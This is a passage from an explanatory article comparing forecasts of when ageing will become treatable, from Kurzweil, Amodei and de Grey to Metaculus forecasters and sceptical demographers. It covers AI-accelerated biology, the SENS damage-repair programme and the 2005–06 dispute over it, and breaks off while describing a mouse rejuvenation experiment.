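# Forecasts of when ageing will be treatable: what researchers, forecasters and investors expect, and how such forecasts have fared

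## What would count as a breakthrough, and how far apart the estimates are

In medicine, ageing is the rise in a person's risk of illness and death over adult life. Many researchers think treatment could slow that rise, and some think treatment could reverse it. Scientists, entrepreneurs and amateur forecasters have predicted when this will happen. The earliest dates are around 2030, while some demographers see no sign of a large change before 2100. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the biology, and partly because they use the same words for different events.

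In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz told the Royal Society that death rates rise exponentially over much of adult life (Kirkwood 2015, *Deciphering death*). *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* puts the doubling time at about eight years, with a slower recorded rise after 80. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits the deaths of American men from 2010 to 2019 with a yearly death rate of 0.000058 × e^(0.085 × age), which doubles every 8.2 years. By that formula, fewer than 2 in 1,000 men die in the year after their 40th birthday, and roughly 50 in 1,000 in the year after their 80th.

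Death rates from most single diseases also rise exponentially over a wide range of ages, according to *On the heterogeneity of human populations as reflected by mortality dynamics*. If one underlying process drives many of these increases, treating that process might delay many diseases at once. This hope is the basis of geroscience, the study of how to slow the biology of ageing.

Forecasts in this field use several easily confused measures of length of life. Life expectancy is the average number of years people would live if the death rates of a given year stayed fixed, counted from birth unless stated otherwise. The OECD's *Life expectancy* calls this the "period" measure and contrasts it with a "cohort" measure, which follows one group and allows for projected changes in its death rates. Remaining life expectancy is the average number of further years for people who have already reached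 a given age. The science writer Andrew Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, gives a worldwide life expectancy of 73.2 years in 2023 and an average age of about 30. Subtracting one from the other gives the average person about 43 more years, but the true figure is higher because the 73.2 average includes people who die in childhood, which a 30-year-old has already survived.

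Maximum lifespan, the greatest age anyone reaches, has not kept pace with life expectancy. In *Will we ever achieve immortality?*, the biologist Venki Ramakrishnan (2026) writes that life expectancy has roughly doubled in 150 years, yet nobody has passed 120 since Jeanne Calment died at 122 in 1997. The Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* explains that much of the past gain came from saving infants and children. The rise is therefore weak evidence that medicine has begun to control ageing itself.

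Healthspan, the years of life spent free of serious disease and disability, can increase even if lifespan doesn't. Many in the field care more about healthspan than lifespan. Steven Kozlowski, a chief scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, told a public meeting in May 2026 that healthspan would be the outcome "most meaningful to patients". The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a non-profit that Congress created to support the FDA, organised the meeting and published the discussion as *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026).

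### The proposed treatments

Some drugs that might slow ageing are already used for other purposes. Metformin treats diabetes, and rapamycin suppresses the immune system in transplant patients. Another group, the senolytics, kills senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay in the tissue and release substances that can harm neighbouring cells.

Partial reprogramming means briefly switching on certain genes so that old cells regain features of young ones without losing their identity. A treated nerve cell, for example, should be younger but still a nerve cell. In January 2026 the FDA cleared the first such treatment, ER-100, for testing in people. *The Anti-Aging Therapeutics Boom* (Contrary Research, 2026) notes that ER-100 is for diseases of the optic nerve, not for ageing.

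Damage repair is the strategy of periodically removing or mending the molecular and cellular damage of ageing instead of slowing its build-up. Its best-known advocate is Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who heads the LEV Foundation, a research charity in California. He sorts the damage into seven categories and expects people to need many therapies at the same time. In an interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen, he counted both senolytics and partial reprogramming among the tools, so the kinds of treatment overlap. The choice of strategy still affects the forecast dates, because a drug that only slows ageing cannot undo the damage a 70-year-old already has, and its full benefit takes decades to show.

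### Four events under one name

A headline about a "cure for ageing" might refer to any of four events, which run here from the least demanding to the most.

*A regulator approves a treatment for ageing itself.* Regulators approve a drug for an indication, the condition named on its label. The FDA has never approved a drug for ageing, and it has not accepted any biomarker of ageing, a measurement meant to show how far or how fast a body has aged and so to stand in for later illness or death. Speakers at the May 2026 meeting disagreed about what a trial should measure instead. Some wanted tests of walking, memory, hearing and other functions, while David Allison of Baylor College of Medicine argued that length of life remains the most credible outcome. If the FDA accepted better function as the outcome, it could approve a drug fairly soon, even one with a modest effect. Without an agreed measure,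 approval of even a good drug could take years. Any forecast of the approval date therefore depends partly on what the FDA will accept as evidence.

Getting an ageing-related drug approved for an ordinary disease is easier still, and forecasts often fail to distinguish this from approval for ageing itself. *Will a senolytic therapy be approved for commercial sale* (Jgalt, 2018) is a question on Metaculus, a forecasting platform that combines its users' probabilities. It concerns FDA approval before 2030, and its wording does not require the approval to be for ageing.

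*A trial shows that one treatment delays several diseases.* Researchers designed such a trial, TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin), more than a decade ago. It would test whether metformin delays a range of age-related diseases, and the FDA discussed the plan with the investigators in 2015. De Grey told the Cypriot business outlet CBN in *The Architect of Longevity* that the money never came. Metaculus' question about the funding, *Funding for a study of anti-aging properties of the diabetes drug Metformin?*, closed with the answer "No". A successful trial might also lead a regulator to approve the drug for ageing, in which case the two events would happen almost together. Approval is lower on the scale only because a regulator might accept less evidence.

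Neither event requires people to live much longer. A drug that postponed heart disease, cancer and dementia by two years would qualify, though most people would notice little difference in how long others lived.

*Treatment adds about 25 years to average life.* Adult death rates double about every eight years of age, so 25 years is about three doublings. People who took the treatment would therefore have to die at roughly one-eighth of today's rate at every adult age. Metaculus asks about a gain of this size in *By 1 January 2067, will any medical interventions for healthy adults extend*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has talked of a larger gain, a doubling of the human lifespan.

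*Longevity escape velocity* is the point at which medical progress adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. De Grey coined the phrase in 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). Escape velocity is a rate of progress, whereas the other events are an approval, a result or an amount. Steele estimates that life expectancy now rises by a couple of months per year. Reaching escape velocity would not make anyone immortal, because accidents would still kill people. Steele also cites several analyses that put the limit on human life at around 150 years.

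Even longevity escape velocity has versions that could be decades apart, depending on who has to reach it. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expects it to "start" with the people most diligent about their health, according to MIT News' report on his lecture, *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. Metaculus' *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021) sets a much harder test, because a whole population's life expectancy has to keep rising at that speed. *Will one person currently alive reach longevity escape velocity?* (2023), on the prediction market Manifold, requires only one person to reach it.

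De Grey gives different dates for different milestones. According to Lifeboat Foundation's notes on a 2025 interview, *Aubrey de Grey — The BIG 2025 Interview*, he estimates that doubling the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice will take three years if he has the funding, and he puts escape velocity in humans in the late 2030s. He told CBN in early 2026 that medicine in 2036 would still lack fully comprehensive rejuvenation.

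Suppose that escape velocity arrives in 2040 and progress then holds at one year per year. The 25-year gain would take until about 2065, though a trial might show a delay in several diseases in the early 2030s. Someone with this view could truthfully answer "about 2032", "2040" or "about 2065" when asked when ageing will be treatable. Escape velocity is the most demanding of the three events, but it need not come last, because progress can reach the required rate before the gains add up to 25 years.

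### How to read a predicted date

Most careful forecasts assign probabilities to a range of dates, and the single year that newspapers quote is usually the median. The median is the date by which a single forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, or the middle answer from a group. In July 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will biological lifespans increase faster than 0.75 years per year?* (2020) was November 2061. The group gave a one-in-four chance that the event would come before December 2055 (the lower quartile) and the same chance that it would come after 2081 (the upper quartile). The upper quartile is about twenty years from the median and the lower quartile is six, so the forecast stretches much further on the late side. The group also gave a 5.4% chance to dates beyond the year 3000, which in practice means never.

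Small changes in wording can shift these forecasts in odd directions. By October 2025, the median date for 0.75 years per year was June 2062, while the forecast for a country gaining a full year per year was May 2054, earlier despite the higher bar. Different groups of users had answered the two questions, and neither date is very reliable to the nearest decade.

Other forecasts fix the year and give the probability. A 53% chance by 2067 implies a median slightly before 2067, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster thinks 2045 is plausible. De Grey's "at least 50%" by 2040 implies a median of 2040 or earlier. Reports of his forecast rarely mention that he also told Jacobsen there was at least a 10% chance of not reaching that point for 100 years.

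Many of the early dates are conditional. De Grey's estimate of about 15 years in Extrapolate's *How We End Aging in 15 Years* assumes that funding catches up. If the funding has a 50% chance of arriving, and escape velocity has a 50% chance once it does, the overall probability is 25%, plus the chance of reaching escape velocity without the funding. In a 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, but that period starts only once what he calls powerful AI exists (*Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024).

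When a forecast was made also matters. In about 2024, de Grey told Jacobsen 12 to 15 years, which meant 2036–2039. The page for his 2026 conversation with the podcaster Peter McCormack lists the same range, which now means 2038–2041.

Some well-known statements cannot be handled this way. Bank of America's *Longevity science advances* quotes Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, on his "hope" that ageing will become something people can control. He attached no probability, and "control" could mean any of the four events. The sceptical demographers forecast an exact event, but it is not a medical breakthrough. The La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely* quotes José Andrade, who worked with colleagues to project past death rates forward for people born between 1939 and 2000. Their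 result describes where existing trends lead, and a treatment unlike anything in the record could overturn it.

The estimates below keep each date with its event and, where there is one, its condition.

| Who | Event | Date | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | FDA approves a senolytic | 33% chance by 2030 | June 2026 |
| Kurzweil, in MIT News | Escape velocity, starting with the most health-conscious | Roughly 2032 | October 2025 |
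| Amodei, in Gizmodo | Doubling of the human lifespan, if AI development goes right | Possibly within 5 to 10 years | January 2025 |
| De Grey, in CBN | Escape velocity | At least 50% chance by 2040 | Early 2026 |
| Zhavoronkov, in Bank of America | Ageing becomes controllable | Hoped for within 20 to 30 years | February 2025 |
| Metaculus users | A country reaches escape velocity | Median May 2054 | October 2025 |
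| Metaculus users | Treatment adds at least 25 years to average life | 53% chance by 2067 | June 2026 |
| Andrade and co-workers, in Max Planck Society | People born in one year live to 100 on average | Not for any birth year from 1939 to 2000 | 2025 |

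## The case for the next ten years: AI speeds up biology

The boldest early forecasts depend on artificial intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expect AI to do in a few years what human biologists would need decades to do. None of them points to a drug that already works against ageing. They and their critics disagree about how much faster thinking would speed up research, given the time needed for experiments on cells and animals and trials in patients.

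### Kurzweil: the computing curve carried into medicine

Kurzweil starts from the price of computing. In March 2025 he told an audience in Barcelona that the computation a dollar buys, after inflation, had grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939 (transcript at LifeArchitect.ai, titled *Ray Kurzweil*). That is a doubling about every year and a half. In 1999 he used the trend to predict human-level AI by 2029. He says most of the experts at a Stanford conference the next year expected it to take about a hundred years. AI has since kept far closer to his schedule than to theirs, which is the best reason to take seriously the dates he predicts for medical advances.

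The medical forecast also assumes that once computers can simulate biology, it will speed up the way computing did. Kurzweil's main example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He told Science Friday that people had worked out about 170,000 shapes, and that AlphaFold 2 then went through 200 million. He expects simulated patients to follow. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (2024), an extract from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expected simulators to produce some key safety and efficacy data in hours by the end of the 2020s. In an interview quoted in The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026), he expected computers to generate millions of possible treatments for each problem and try them on "simulated humans" by 2030.

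He measures the result in months of life regained for each year lived. Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025) quotes his 2024 TED talk: "you lose a year, you get back four months." In Barcelona he said that only people who are careful about healthcare and nutrition get back four months, and that by 2032 they would get back twelve.

Going from four months to twelve in seven years means doubling about every four and a half years, which is much slower than computing. The growth rate matters far more than the starting point. Steele puts the gain for the general population at a couple of months a year, and starting from two months instead of four delays the crossing by only one doubling, to about 2036. But if the yearly gain stays flat, the crossing never comes, and demographers who study the longest-lived countries see gains slowing down. Kurzweil answers that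 people always expect the next twenty years to resemble the last twenty, and that exponential growth makes this a mistake. He has eighty years of price data for computing, but for medicine these talks give only today's four months and a prediction of twelve.

Kurzweil's current date for escape velocity is 2032, for the health-conscious first, but some press reports in 2026 still give his earlier date of 2029. He gave 2029 in a Playboy interview in 2016, and again in early 2024 in *AI escape velocity*, an interview with the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners. In StarTalk's *Could We Someday Live Forever?* he tied the 2029 date to people who keep in touch with the new technology. His book, published in June 2024, gives "around 2030" for "the most diligent and informed people". By the Barcelona talk he had moved to 2032, and he gave the same year at MIT in October 2025 and in the interview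 that The News International reported in June 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Год прожит — год возвращён*, links the 2032 date to a February 2026 interview with Boston magazine. The old date still appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Reaching Longevity Escape Velocity by 2029*, among other places, and the two are easy to mix up because 2029 remains his date for human-level AI.

He expects ageing itself to take longer, with the book predicting that medical nanorobots will largely beat both diseases and ageing by the end of the 2030s. The nanorobots would move through the blood, destroying microbes and adjusting hormones, nutrients and waste. In his view, the drugs of the 2020s only have to keep people alive until then. Steele gives an everyday example of how one treatment can keep someone alive for the next. A child of the 1950s escapes polio through a new vaccine, takes statins for high cholesterol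 in the 2000s, and so lives long enough to receive a cancer treatment of the 2020s.

Kurzweil's present-day examples are more modest. He says that a recent drug has cut his "bad" cholesterol to 10 and that an external artificial pancreas handles his diabetes, so he no longer worries about heart disease or diabetes. Both treatments are advances against major diseases, but neither slows the ageing of the rest of the body.

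The simulated patient is the weakest part of this argument. AlphaFold could learn from those 170,000 known shapes, and researchers could check its predictions against new ones. Nobody has a comparable record of people whose ageing a treatment has slowed, because no such people are known to exist. Kurzweil accepts that a simulation could miss something and pass a dangerous drug, and he expects political and bureaucratic resistance. He replies that simulated trials can cover vastly more patients than real ones, with many more combinations of illness. The larger numbers help if the model of the body is right, but they can't correct a mistake in it about how people age, because every simulated patient would share that mistake.

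### Amodei: a century of biology in a decade

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks what would still limit research if intelligence were plentiful, and he rejects the idea of an overnight explosion. His forecast assumes "powerful AI", which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work alone for days or weeks, and it can direct experiments through laboratory equipment or human staff. Millions of copies would run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

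Much of this description now fits. By December 2026 AI had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. The best models, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Running a biology programme from first idea to finished treatment goes beyond this, so people can still disagree about whether the AI Amodei described has arrived. If it arrived at the end of 2026, his five to ten years end between late 2031 and late 2036.

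He borrows from economics the idea that extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as another pilot is no use to an air force with no planes. He names several such limits in biology. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of long-term outcomes in people can take decades. Good data are scarce because a measurement seldom isolates the one effect a researcher cares about. The body is so complicated that changing one part has effects elsewhere that are hard to predict. Clinical trials later add bureaucracy and legal requirements.

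Having granted all this, he argues that a small number of discoveries drive most of the progress. He has in mind tools and methods such as the gene editor CRISPR, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He puts their number at perhaps one a year and credits them with more than half of all progress in biology. He then gives three reasons to think that talent limits their supply:

- The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck.
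- Many could have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general.
- Successful projects are often small and neglected, so money doesn't seem to be the limit.

Most of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams, or many copies of an AI, can pursue them at the same time. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, which would give 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum time.

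Amodei's argument is weakest in the step from tools to treatments. He says that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries, but it can follow slowly. Researchers turned CRISPR into a gene editor in 2012, and regulators approved the first medicine made with it, for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023. Amodei would reply that powerful AI speeds up the later work too, since he imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments as well as analysing data.

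Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge study to distinguish its benefit from chance, while a drug with a large effect needs far fewer patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID, for example, in nine months. But Kurzweil often points out that finding the vaccine took two days, so testing and production took up nearly all of that time. Vaccine trials in a pandemic also produce results quickly because people catch the virus within weeks, whereas ageing takes decades to do its harm. Amodei recognises this problem and hopes for cell and animal models that better predict results in humans. He says drugs against ageing are where researchers most need a faster way to learn from each attempt.

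### Would that double the human lifespan?

Amodei bases many of his medical predictions on long-running trends that he expects AI to speed up. He notes, for example, that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, and he expects reductions of 95% or more. A century of 2% annual declines would reduce death rates by 87%, so his forecast goes beyond even a century of progress at that rate.

He applies the same reasoning to lifespan: life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so a compressed 21st century could double it again, to 150. At Davos in January 2025 he called a doubling "not at all crazy" and said AI might bring it in five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. He suggests that escape velocity might follow once lifespan reached 150, though he does not guarantee that biology allows it.

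Amodei concedes that life expectancy rose in the last century mostly because fewer people died young, and that slowing ageing will take different treatments. He claims a precedent only for the size of the change.

Doubling the average lifespan to about 150 would take a much more powerful treatment for people who are already adults than for children not yet born. Among American men from 2010 to 2019, death rates doubled with every 8.2 years of age. A treatment that halved the speed of that rise would lift average lifespan from about 79 years to about 142 if given from birth, but only to about 105 if given from age 40. For 40-year-olds to reach 150 on average, they would have to age at less than a quarter of the normal speed from then on, or medicine would have to undo damage they already have.

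He also writes that some drugs raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live 200 years, so humans are not at a theoretical limit. Ramakrishnan, who is much more cautious about treatment, agrees that there is no single natural limit. But he explains the centuries-long lives of bowhead whales and Greenland sharks by evolution. An animal that predators rarely kill benefits from maintaining its body for longer, and natural selection favours that maintenance over many generations. The turtles are evidence that a long-lived body is possible, but not that a drug could give a human one.

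In a 2025 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which Steele quotes, Hassabis said that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so", which would be about 2035. He added "I don't see why not", which means he sees no obstacle but doesn't show how likely he thinks success is. He was talking about disease rather than ageing, but the two overlap heavily because the diseases that kill most people in rich countries become more common with age. Ending them all would cut adult death rates by more than most forecasts of escape velocity require.

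### What AI had done in biology by late 2026

AlphaFold is the clearest success. Amodei calls it a proof of principle, because it beat decades of careful physical modelling, but also a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists look for molecules that fit it, but it doesn't help them choose which protein to target or predict what will happen to a patient when a drug blocks that protein.

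AI-designed drugs have reached patients. Insilico Medicine, Zhavoronkov's company, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and mostly affects older people. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. This is evidence from patients, which simulations alone cannot provide, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain because the trial was designed mainly to test safety and had fewer than 20 people in each group.

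AI is also being used in laboratory work on ageing. In 2025 OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences reported training a language model to redesign two of the proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory dishes, the redesigned proteins raised markers of this change more than 50-fold compared with the natural versions. The treated cells also showed less DNA damage. But partial reprogramming has to stop before cells become stem cells, and more potent proteins could make it harder to stop in time.

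NewLimit, another start-up, uses AI models to choose which combinations of genes to test in old cells. The company's founder has announced a prototype drug that "reverses the age of some human cells", according to The News International. Partial reprogramming has already been tried in a person, though little of the credit goes to AI. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, a doctor in California injected ER-100, which the molecular biologist David Sinclair helped invent, into the left eye of a man in his early 70s with advanced glaucoma. Even if the treatment works in the eye, that would be little evidence that it could treat ageing in the whole body.

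Medicine as a whole is moving quickly, which fits Amodei's view that many advances can happen in parallel. Steele lists several recent examples. A gene editor sharply lowered cholesterol by switching off one gene in the liver. Ten of 12 people with type 1 diabetes stopped needing insulin injections after receiving cells grown from stem cells. A vaccine tailored to each patient's tumour has had impressive results against melanoma. Steele does not credit AI with any of these advances, and each deals with one disease. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, notes that most work on ageing itself is still in cells, animals or early human studies. Nobody has yet shown that any treatment, AI-designed or otherwise, slows ageing in people.

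### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

AI has advanced in mathematics partly because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and cheaply, so an AI system can try an enormous number of ideas and learn at once which ones work. Testing a drug against ageing is much slower, because researchers have to see whether the animals or people who take it live longer. A mouse lives about two years, so a decade allows about five full-lifespan experiments in sequence, however many run in parallel. Starting with older mice saves time, but the results still have to hold up in humans, who live some forty times as long.

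FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan* describes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz's view that detailed computer models of individual patients could cut trials from years to months or even weeks, because researchers would know in advance who is likely to respond. Choosing the right patients makes a trial smaller, but it makes the trial shorter only if the benefit shows up early, and a delay in dementia or death does not. The same page warns that "a plausible explanation is not evidence" and that the mechanisms an AI proposes can be wrong.

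Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable biomarker of ageing, which could provide a faster check on whether a drug was working. He adds that the biomarker must be "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

The danger is greater when AI does the searching. Suppose a blood test predicts death well in untreated people, and an AI looks through millions of molecules for the one that most improves the test result. Some molecules will improve it by slowing ageing, but others will change the blood without affecting ageing, and a wider search will find more of these. To tell them apart, researchers have to follow treated people until they fall ill or die, which is the long wait the biomarker was meant to avoid. They could shorten the wait by studying drugs that millions already take, using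 blood samples stored years ago. But those drugs have modest effects at best, so a biomarker that passes this check might still mislead researchers about a much stronger treatment.

Ramakrishnan's article shows that biologists can explain ageing far better than they can treat it. They can say why a mouse ages faster than a bat of the same size, and why evolution keeps genes that help animals when young but harm them when old. Some genes that prevent cancer in youth, for example, contribute to ageing later. This knowledge doesn't amount to a therapy, and a drug that blocked such a gene might allow cancer to develop.

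In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that doubling the human lifespan would take really major breakthroughs. Amodei would agree, since his argument depends on AI making such breakthroughs ten times as often. They disagree about whether a decade is long enough to find out which of the breakthroughs work in people.

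## The case for the 2030s: repairing damage faster than it builds up

Aubrey de Grey's date is close to Kurzweil's, but he does not count on AI to meet it. He told McCormack that AI cannot replace biological experiments nobody has done yet. He thinks medicine only has to remove enough damage to keep people alive until better repairs arrive, and that it can do so without fully understanding ageing or stopping it.

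The idea of living from one treatment to the next predates de Grey. John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine Astounding Science Fiction, described it in an April 1949 editorial, which the longevity blog Fight Aging! reprinted in *John W. Campbell, Editor of Astounding Science Fiction, Described Actuarial Escape Velocity*. Campbell thought that about twenty years of research might add thirty years of useful life, and that those thirty years might be enough for research to add forty more. He guessed that the first child who could keep gaining years this way had already been born. Research did not add thirty years of life in the next two decades, and Campbell died of heart disease in 1971, aged 61.

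De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, gave the idea a list of treatments and a number for how fast progress has to be.

### Seven kinds of damage

De Grey uses "damage" to mean the lasting side effects of keeping a body running. A young body carries some of it without harm, and disease begins when there is more than the tissues can tolerate. In 2004 he thought a repair was foreseeable for each of his seven categories of damage.

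| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Cells that die without being replaced | Stem cells and growth factors |
| Unwanted cells, such as senescent cells | Killing them |
| Mutations in the cell nucleus that lead to cancer | Removing cells' ability to rebuild telomeres, the chromosome tips that tumours must keep renewing |
| Mutations in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy | Backup copies of the genes, placed in the nucleus |
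| Waste inside cells | Enzymes taken from microbes |
| Waste between cells, such as amyloid | Vaccines that prompt the immune system to clear it |
| Cross-links that stiffen tissue | Drugs that break them |

LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* argues that repair, besides helping people who are already old, should be safer than slowing ageing. Slowing ageing means changing the body's chemistry, which is so interconnected that changing one part tends to disturb others. Removing damage should have fewer side effects because the damage is already harmful.

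De Grey also expects little from drugs that imitate calorie restriction, the severe diet that lengthens the lives of mice. Other gerontologists hoped such drugs might add 20% to human life. He argued that long-lived species gain a much smaller percentage, and probably not much more time than a mouse gains.

Each repair can be partial, but nearly every kind of damage has to be treated. If doctors cleared six kinds and ignored the seventh, the seventh would still kill people at roughly the usual age. Under this theory, any single repair should therefore have little effect when researchers test it alone. The theory also fails if the list omits an important kind of damage. De Grey counts mutations in the nucleus only where they cause cancer, which other researchers dispute.

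### How fast progress has to be

A person's remaining life expectancy falls by less than a year with each birthday. The formula for American men quoted earlier gives a 60-year-old about 22.7 more years and a 61-year-old about 21.9. The fall is less than a year because the 61-year-old has survived a year in which some of his contemporaries died. The yearly fall shrinks with age, to about half a year by 80.

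In *Escape Velocity* de Grey worked with death rates instead. He pointed out that at the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age, so if medicine cut death rates at every age by 10% a year, a person's risk would stop rising. In the formula for American men, risk rises slightly more slowly with age, so an 8% annual cut is enough to hold it level. The usual definition of escape velocity requires adding a full year to a 60-year-old's remaining life expectancy every year, which takes an annual cut of about 10%.

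How much longer someone lives depends heavily on the age at which they join this process. A 60-year-old man whose risk of death stayed level from then on would live another 105 years on average. An 80-year-old man would live another 19, because his risk would stay at a much higher level. De Grey concluded from this that if death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150.

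Real therapies would arrive in steps. De Grey's example was a first generation that lengthens healthy life by 30%, which gives its users about 20 more years to wait for the second. Suppose the first generation arrives in 2040 and gives a 60-year-old man the death risk of a 40-year-old, and new therapies in 2060 and 2080 each take another 20 years off his risk. In the last column below, the second therapy comes ten years late, in 2070, and the third follows in 2090.

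| Year | His age | Alive with no treatment | Alive with therapies on time | Alive with the second therapy ten years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 80 | 61% | 91% | 91% |
| 2070 | 90 | 27% | 89% | 79% |
| 2080 | 100 | 4% | 83% | 74% |
| 2090 | 110 | Under 0.1% | 81% | 63% |

The delay in therapy does lasting harm. On the original schedule, his risk of dying moves between that of a 40-year-old and that of a 60-year-old, and he has about a 9% chance of dying in each 20-year round. After the delay, his risk moves between that of a 50-year-old and that of a 70-year-old, and his chance of dying is 19% in every round from then on, unless a later therapy reverses the extra ten years of ageing.

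The example also assumes that each new therapy is as strong as the first. If the later ones took off ten years instead of twenty, his risk would rise by the equivalent of ten years of age per round, and he would eventually die of ageing. De Grey thinks the repairs can keep improving without new conceptual breakthroughs. But the first generation will presumably clear the easiest damage, leaving the second with the damage that resisted treatment. Nobody has yet been through one round, so there is no evidence on whether the second would be harder.

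### Does a gain of three months a year put us a quarter of the way there?

Popular accounts often start from how much life expectancy already rises each year. Kurzweil puts the gain at four months for health-conscious people, and Steele puts it at a couple of months for everyone. These figures don't necessarily mean that medicine is a third or a sixth of the way to gaining twelve months a year.

Those population figures are for life expectancy at birth, which can rise without any gain for someone aged 60. For example, preventing one infant death in every 1,000 births adds nearly a month to life expectancy at birth but doesn't lengthen the lives of people who are already adults.

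Even when death rates fall by the same percentage at every age, older people gain less life expectancy. Under the formula for American men, a 2% fall in one year would add nearly three months to life expectancy at birth, a little over two months at 60 and about six weeks at 80. A steady 2% a year would therefore give a 60-year-old less than a fifth of the gain that escape velocity requires.

De Grey doesn't use the popular argument. He told CBN that the lifespan people can reach with the best available care is "hardly increasing at all at present". He expects this to continue until most of the repairs can be used together, so he measures progress by how quickly researchers develop the separate repairs. This is consistent with his theory, but human death rates can't support his forecast until very late, so until then the evidence has to come from animals.

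### The dispute of 2005 and 2006

De Grey called his programme SENS, for Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence. In November 2005, 28 researchers on ageing objected in a joint statement in the journal EMBO Reports that none of its therapies had ever lengthened the life of any organism. They also thought it far from plausible that the programme would reverse ageing within their lifetimes.

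In July of that year, the magazine Technology Review had already offered a prize to anyone who could show that SENS was, in the words of the rules, "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". The magazine and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had created, were each to pay half of the $20,000, according to Live Science's *One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say*. Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy* records five entries, of which three met the terms. In July 2006 the judges decided that none of the three had succeeded, though they agreed that the entry by the biologist Preston Estep and his colleagues was the most eloquent.

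The genome scientist Craig Venter, one of the five judges, wrote that Estep's team had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, but that its proponents "have not made a compelling case for it". Another judge, Nathan Myhrvold, thought Estep's team raised many reasons for doubt but were too quick to call ideas unscientific (quoted in jwbats, *SENS Withstands Three Challenges*, 2006). The magazine's editor, Jason Pontin, gave Estep's team his half of the money anyway, which Fight Aging! complained about in *On the SENS Challenge Result* (2006).

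Both sides claimed to be right. Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, complained that nobody on the panel had relevant expertise. De Grey replied in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the SENS Challenge Result* that the outcome showed how unwise his colleagues had been to denounce SENS so loudly. The contest tested only whether SENS deserved debate, which is a very low bar. An idea can deserve debate and still be wrong, or be right but a century away, so the verdict doesn't help predict when ageing will be treatable.

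One of the critics' objections is weaker now. Researchers have since reported that killing senescent cells, one of the repairs on de Grey's list, lengthened the lives of mice. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, a later scholarly comparison, treats SENS as one of two prominent frameworks for ageing, which biologists now agree has many interacting causes. The critics' larger doubt was whether the repairs would together produce rejuvenation, and until recently nobody had tested several of them at once on a large scale.

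### The mouse experiments

De Grey's proposed demonstration is "robust mouse rejuvenation". In 2004 he defined it as trebling the remaining life of mice that had already lived two-thirds of their normal span, and thought it had a high probability of happening within ten years if funders provided perhaps $100 million a year. The present definition is easier to meet. Treatment starts at about 18 months in mice that normally live 30 months on average, and must add 12 months to both the mean and the maximum lifespan, which doubles the average remaining life.

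The first attempt, RMR1, ran from early 2023 to February 2025 at a laboratory in Syracuse, New York. It used 1,000 mice of a standard strain, in ten groups of 50 for each sex, and treatment began at about 19 months. The scientists tested four treatments, alone and in combination:

- rapamycin, mixed into the food for the rest of the animals' lives;
- a senolytic, a form of the cancer drug navitoclax;
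- a gene therapy for telomerase, the enzyme that rebuilds telomeres;
- blood stem cells from young donors.

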